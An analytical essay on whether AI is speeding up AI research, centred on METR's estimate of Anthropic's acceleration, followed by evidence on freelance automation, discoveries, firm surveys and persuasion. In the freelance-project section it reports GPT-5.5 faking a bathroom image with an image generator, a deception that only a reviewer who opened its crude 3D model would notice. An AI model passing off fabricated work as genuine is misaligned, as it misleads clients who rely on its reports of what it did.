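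AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The unreleased models stayed above the old trend, which makes that explanation harder to defend.

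METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought the rate was likely "around twice" the old one, but would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit when it describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

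### How firm the 1.9 is

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The range is wide partly because the measured change in pace depends on the choice of scale, unless the models compared are similar in capability. METR compared the average pace over 19 months with the average over the next 12, and Anthropic's models became much more capable in that time. The later period therefore looks faster on a scale that stretches the upper levels and slower on one that compresses them.

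The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

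The rate of capability growth has nearly doubled before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that growth in the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration of this size. METR's baseline period begins at about that time, so the increase METR measured comes on top of the earlier one.

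### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

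The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 units a year, AI supplied about 0.72 of the additional 0.9 units, or 38% of the 1.9 total.

One researcher said in an interview that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, but that with AI they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came mostly from people working with AI rather than from the full automation that many growth models assume.

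*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an imminent plateau at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about later years, because if research labour and experimental compute are complements, a compute shortage becomes severe only once labour has far outgrown compute.

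Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also redacted key intermediate measures, forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

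Readers can dispute the figure of 1.9 because METR published its range and the reasons for it, but they have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

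### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses four assumptions to estimate that research labour would have to increase about tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

She first assumes that AI alone doubled the growth of overall capability. She measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

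She then assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so that algorithms had to supply all of the extra growth:

speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of past progress

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

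Her third assumption is that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in research. In the Cobb-Douglas model (the CES function with an elasticity of substitution of one), the pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas become harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the doubling takes more labour than first producing it. She therefore raises her estimate to about ten, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

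The first two assumptions have a large effect. The table shows how much labour is needed at the start of the acceleration, before ideas become harder to find, under different interpretations of METR's results.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithms supplied half of past progress | Algorithms supplied four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (80% of the rise to 1.4) | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.72 (80% of the rise to 1.9) | 6.0 times | 3.6 times |
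| 2.00 (Cotra's assumption) | 9.0 times | 5.1 times |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, the share for algorithms is high, so the last column is the better guide and AI needed to add less labour than Cotra supposes.

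The third assumption, that labour has an exponent of one-half, also affects the result. With an exponent of one-third, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27.

The adjustment for harder ideas could be much larger than hers. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now grows 2.5 times as fast, which takes 6.25 times the labour at first. After six months, efficiency is 2.3 times what it would have been on the old trend. In Jones's equation with no duplicated effort, maintaining the pace then takes 32 times the labour if the return to research is 1, or 14 times if it is 2. Tenfold is therefore reasonable only if AI's help began recently, the return to research is high, or AI caused less than a full doubling.

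Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. This is more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much in the same hour. She notes that this tenfold speed-up is close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff report. The match adds little support, because the staff figure comes from an informal poll.

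### What a doubling shows about compounding

A higher speed is not the same as a speed that keeps rising. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research, and can hold it there. In the growth model with partly automated research, if other inputs keep growing steadily and the strength of the loop stays constant at a value below one,

long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency = growth without the loop ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

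A feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate, a strength of two-thirds triples it, and 0.9 makes it ten times as high. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength at 0.59, which would multiply the growth rate by 2.4, close to the algorithmic speedup that METR's result requires. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

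The doubled growth rate in AECI scores fits a self-sustaining loop that has just passed the threshold as well as it fits amplification with a limit, because the two look alike at first. Another year of data would help distinguish them. Growth at the same doubled rate would suggest amplification with a limit. If scores instead grow three or four times as fast as in 2024–2025, a self-sustaining loop becomes more plausible, provided that growth in chips and hiring has not also sped up.

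Because ideas get harder to find, as Cotra points out, progress would slowly return to its old rate if AI multiplied research labour by some fixed factor and then stopped improving as a researcher. A doubling that lasts for years would therefore show that AI's contribution keeps growing. One year is too short to show this, especially as METR attributes much of the first few months to other causes.

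Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that further capability gains will speed up researchers even more, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Anthropic makes a similar argument from its own data. According to The Decoder, the company argues that the speed-up would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people now handle only a single-digit percentage of the work. But by Amdahl's law, the speed-up keeps compounding only while the human share keeps shrinking.

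### What other companies report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

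A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot while only keeping progress steady. Or AI's contribution may have grown since Google collected the data. But an interview remark is much weaker evidence than a measured index, and Google has not published the data needed to resolve the question.

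The contrast between the two companies suggests that Anthropic's doubling may not be typical. Both have capable coding agents, so having them is not enough to double the pace of progress. The companies may differ in how they use AI, how much compute each researcher has, or how they build their capability indices.

OpenAI's main published figure, a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding agents, measures an input. It shows that the company finds the agents worth the compute, but not how much research they produce. If returns to agents diminish steeply, a hundredfold increase in compute could bring a modest increase in results.

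In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind the estimate, so a shared bias could affect both the work and its assessment.

Extrapolating from these two months gives very different dates. If Claude's share of the work kept growing linearly, Claude would lead half of it by about February 2027 and all of it by early 2028. If the ratio of Claude-led to human-led work kept multiplying at the same rate, Claude would have passed half in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. None of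 these extrapolations allows for the remaining work being harder to hand over.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his view that algorithms have driven most progress, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need compute. His statement therefore supports the importance of research in the feedback loop, but it leaves open whether more AI labour can speed up that research without more chips.

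Company revenue is evidence about the slower loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he covered. Much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, which can happen even if neither company's own growth speeds up.

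### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's best-known internal figures measure code output. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

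Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does not help with the other half, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a researcher's output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

No one has measured how easily extra code can replace other research work, but Kwa found that this hardly affects the result. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel when output has grown about 7.4-fold (e²).

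They no longer cancel at 45-fold. The table shows the results of applying Kwa's equations to both figures. σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

| σ | Coding speed per hour (8-fold output) | Researcher output | Coding speed per hour (45-fold output) | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times | 550 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 45 times | 6.7 times |
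| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times | 23 times | 12.2 times |

The eightfold figure yields nearly the same result in every row, whereas the later figure is compatible with a fourfold to twelvefold gain. The later figure, though more impressive, is therefore less informative about research, at least until someone measures how Anthropic's staff now spend their time.

Both figures also depend on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase would be 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate would then drop to about 2 after he allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Researchers also write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from staff include an interactive map of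 a project's tasks and a complete reworking of the project's statistics for a single check. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Faster researchers still need compute for experiments, so research overall speeds up by less than each researcher does. Kwa cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. In this model, a 2.83-fold gain for each researcher speeds up research overall by 1.77 times, and doubling the overall speed would require a 3.5-fold gain. This helps explain how Anthropic could report in April 2026 that its acceleration was well short of a doubling even though its code output had multiplied.

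### What people say about their own productivity

Companies and researchers also ask staff how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

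When people change what they do because of AI, their speed can rise much more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to spend a day on one analysis. With AI, the analysis takes half a day, and the researcher spends the other half building four dashboards that would each have taken a day by hand. The day's work would once have taken five days, so the researcher is five times as fast. But if each dashboard is worth a twentieth as much as the analysis, the value of the day's work has risen by only 20%.

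The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. The estimates rise steadily, but respondents gave the first from memory and were guessing at the last.

METR gives several reasons to treat these self-reported gains with caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know the research on errors in such estimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. In its 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower.

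Anthropic staff report larger gains. The median answer in a March 2026 survey was a fourfold gain in output. In October, staff who voted by emoji in informal polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic information about the earlier survey, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) had already criticized a smaller survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

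The rise from fourfold to twelvefold probably reflects some real improvement, since the models became more capable in those months. But the two polls may have used different questions, and neither compares what staff achieved with what they would have achieved without AI. Randomized trials could provide that comparison, but many developers no longer want to work without AI, and METR (2026) suspects that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour in its newer trial further distorted the sample.

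METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, since managers decide what to spend on AI and can see the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Forecasts and outcomes

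Forecasts made before the acceleration test how well people understand it. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that range. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise, his forecast corresponds to an overall rate of 1.19 to 1.38 times the old one, which is slightly below even the 1.4-fold estimate. METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so he could still prove right.

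Earlier forecasts are harder to score. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gathered predictions from experts and from superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. It defined progress in effective compute as the factor by which developers would have had to increase an older model's training compute, with the algorithms of its time, to match a newer model. A newer model with twice the compute and twice the algorithmic efficiency represents a fourfold gain.

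AECI points and effective compute are different units, so a doubling in the rate of AECI gains means a doubling in the growth rate of effective compute only if each additional point always takes the same percentage increase in compute. Estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress would help with the conversion, but the company redacted them.

METR's assessment led many forecasters to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its timelines and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress could begin very soon. These revisions respond to the same assessment, so they are not independent evidence, and none of the outside forecasters could examine what Anthropic had removed.

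Researchers still disagree considerably. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a debate between Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of returns to research in computer chess, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

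## What greater capability achieves outside AI research

People outside AI companies benefit from greater capability only when it produces something they can use, such as an animation that a client will pay for or a warning about a security flaw. This takes what Cunningham and colleagues call broad capabilities, which may not improve at the same rate as the narrow ones used to improve algorithms. The recent acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

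### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents do paid freelance work well enough for a client to accept it. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and had a median cost of $200 (mean $633).

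An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges agreed 94% of the time, though agreement is usually high when judges reject nearly everything.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap and made up 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were basic. Over a third of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

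By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of this rise. The first agents had one hour per project, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a second agent that criticized their work. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other models.

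The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A model with twice the time horizon on programming tasks therefore won't necessarily complete twice as much freelance work.

### When work becomes good enough

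A client can't do much with three-quarters of a floor plan, so an agent can improve for a long time before its work is worth paying for. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies between projects in a bell curve, and clients accept everything above a fixed threshold. An acceptance rate of 2.5% then means that the agent's average work is 1.96 standard deviations below the threshold. The gap is 1.00 at 15.8% and 0.22 at 41.3%. In this model, the improvement from July (15.8%) to November (41.3%) was smaller than the one before it (0.78 standard deviations compared with 0.96) but added almost twice as many acceptable projects.

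Three further improvements of 0.78 each would raise the rate to 71%, then 91%, then 98%. Like bounded utility, the rate would level off even though the agents kept improving.

The benefit to a client can change even more abruptly. Suppose a client always tries an agent first, for $150, and hires a professional for $633 if the agent fails. This saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 24% of the time. At a 15.8% success rate the client loses about $50 per project on average, and at 41.3% the client saves about $111. The saving would be smaller if agents still succeeded mainly on cheap projects.

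Clients also have to check the work. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this with an AI judge, but the judge rated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% when people did the rating. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened its crude 3D model would have noticed.

Doing a job takes more than completing projects. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that each project brief contains everything the agent needs, whereas employees have to ask questions and know how their company works. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

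Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. A model that scores 65% may still be very useful to an employee who can do the rest of the task, though it may be of little use to an employer who wants to hand over the whole task.

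### Flaws, theorems and algorithms

Discoveries are another useful result, and many leave a public record. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checked these records for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a likely acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in algorithm optimization. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

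The table shows security flaws disclosed in four sets of software, with the 2026 figures converted to a yearly pace.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI or AI security firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
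| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The extra flaws were not all trivial. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number of flaws rated above low severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than six months. AI was credited in only three of those 14. It may have helped find others uncredited, or people may simply have searched harder, so the records can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

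The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, according to figures METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck, while the number of disclosed flaws rose 45%. The difference could mean that many of the new discoveries matter little, that programmers are fixing flaws before anyone attacks them, which would be a benefit, or that the attacks haven't come to light yet.

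In mathematics, METR used five existing lists of open problems. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three problems or parts of problems from these lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. The lists are too short to give a reliable rate. For example, 13 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 were solved from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Counting a half-solved problem as one, three more were solved in 2026 by mid-August, two of them with AI. At the old rate, the probability of at least three solutions in that period would be about 11%.

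Other counts are larger but harder to interpret. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, though not every paper reports a discovery. Paul Erdős's problems also seem to have been solved at a faster rate, but the solution dates are unreliable, and the rise began in 2024, before AI had solved many of them.

The most important result came in November 2026, after METR's note, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and appears on three of METR's five lists. Teams of agents also formalized large proofs that autumn, but these mainly confirmed known mathematics. Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The Riemann proof alone can't establish a rate of discovery, but it adds to the evidence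 that AI capability doesn't level off at the human level.

Algorithms improved much more steadily. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running series it examined. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with almost no credited help from language models. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time for training a small image-recognition model by about 23%, but earlier contestants had made improvements of similar size.

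METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known results in all five optimization problems they tried. METR suggests that people may have spent more on using AI to find security flaws, that AI may suit some fields better, that the data may be worse in others, or that companies may keep improvements secret. Companies could plausibly be hiding improvements in AI training methods, but secrecy is less likely for chess programs, whose developers publish their work. As in the speedruns, the room left for improvement probably matters too, since old software contains many flaws that nobody has looked for.

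### What executives report

Company surveys show much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Slow adoption is one explanation. Most of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what a person achieved in those hours, output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size, though it would be large for a whole economy.

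Firms may also lack what AI needs to be useful, such as well-organized data, staff who can check its work or affordable machines. Robots are an extreme example. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that they can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, at least in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. While robots remain this expensive, more intelligent software would not help much unless it also made them cheaper to design and build.

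The third possibility is that returns are low, and AI would do little for these firms even with full adoption and the right equipment. The survey is weak evidence for this because it appeared in February 2026 and mostly covered older models. If nobody will pay for work below a certain standard, agents that complete 2.5% of freelance projects should have almost no effect on a company's accounts, however valuable the next improvement proves.

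Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing firms that use current models heavily with similar firms that don't, and checking whether the heavy users gain more after reorganizing their work. If even the reorganized firms gained nothing, low returns would be the best explanation.

More recent freelance-market data suggest that AI is changing what clients buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Some clients may be using AI to attempt bigger projects instead of buying the same work for less. But projects that involve AI may have been more ambitious to begin with, so AI may not have caused their larger budgets.

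### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking how much a task benefits from more intelligence when everything else it requires stays the same, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". These returns depend on what limits the task. Amodei compared intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use without enough planes.

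| Main limit | Example | What more intelligence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Proving a theorem | Often a great deal, until someone solves the problem |
| Experiment time | Testing a drug in patients | Better choice of drugs, but no faster recovery |
| Data | Particle physics | Better use of existing measurements |
| Unpredictability | Long-range weather forecasts | Slightly longer useful forecasts |
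| Human consent | Building a power line | Better plans, which people can still reject |

This classification fits much of the evidence. Mathematicians and people who search for security flaws are limited mainly by thought, and AI has helped them most. But the classification doesn't explain the steady pace of the algorithm series, since improving a chess program also depends largely on thought and quick tests.

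Unpredictability can make returns fall especially fast. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the present ten times as accurately extends a forecast by only about 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds the same amount. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements may gain almost nothing.

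A shortage of data is less permanent. In Asia Times, Noah Smith quotes Clifford Sosin's argument that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". That is true of reasoning alone, but an AI system can also suggest which measurements to make. Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, whose exceptionally smooth mirrors depend on more small techniques than any one employee knows. If factories recorded such work with cameras and sensors, AI could combine the techniques and suggest improvements. That would require a lot of data processing but not necessarily more intelligence than people have.

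The limit on a task can also change as AI improves. Once AI has designed a hundred promising drugs, for example, clinical trials become the bottleneck. Amodei expects such bottlenecks to dominate at first, but thinks AI will increasingly get around them, for instance by designing experiments that give faster answers. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, an enormous speed-up but still only about tenfold.

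### Persuasion above the human level

The need for human consent may limit what greater intelligence can achieve, though AI can try to change people's minds. Persuasion is a useful test of whether returns level off near the human level, because people have practised it throughout history and some are expert at it. Smith has suggested that people may already be close to the limit in some everyday uses of language and judgement.

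In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that AI persuasiveness doesn't level off at that of human experts, at least in conversations of this kind. The donations matter most because people can say they have changed their minds without acting on it.

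A comparison between AI and people doesn't show how much each gain in capability adds. Researchers would need to test successive models on similar audiences, with the same amount of time and information, and see whether donations keep rising. Some of AI's advantage may also come from recalling relevant facts quickly rather than from better judgement about people. Donors have limited money, so AI's threefold advantage over canvassers can't keep tripling.

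Many decisions also require the consent of people who never talk to the AI. A company that wants to build a power line may need agreement from landowners, regulators and courts. A chatbot that can persuade most of the landowners can't shorten the hearings or make a judge talk to it.
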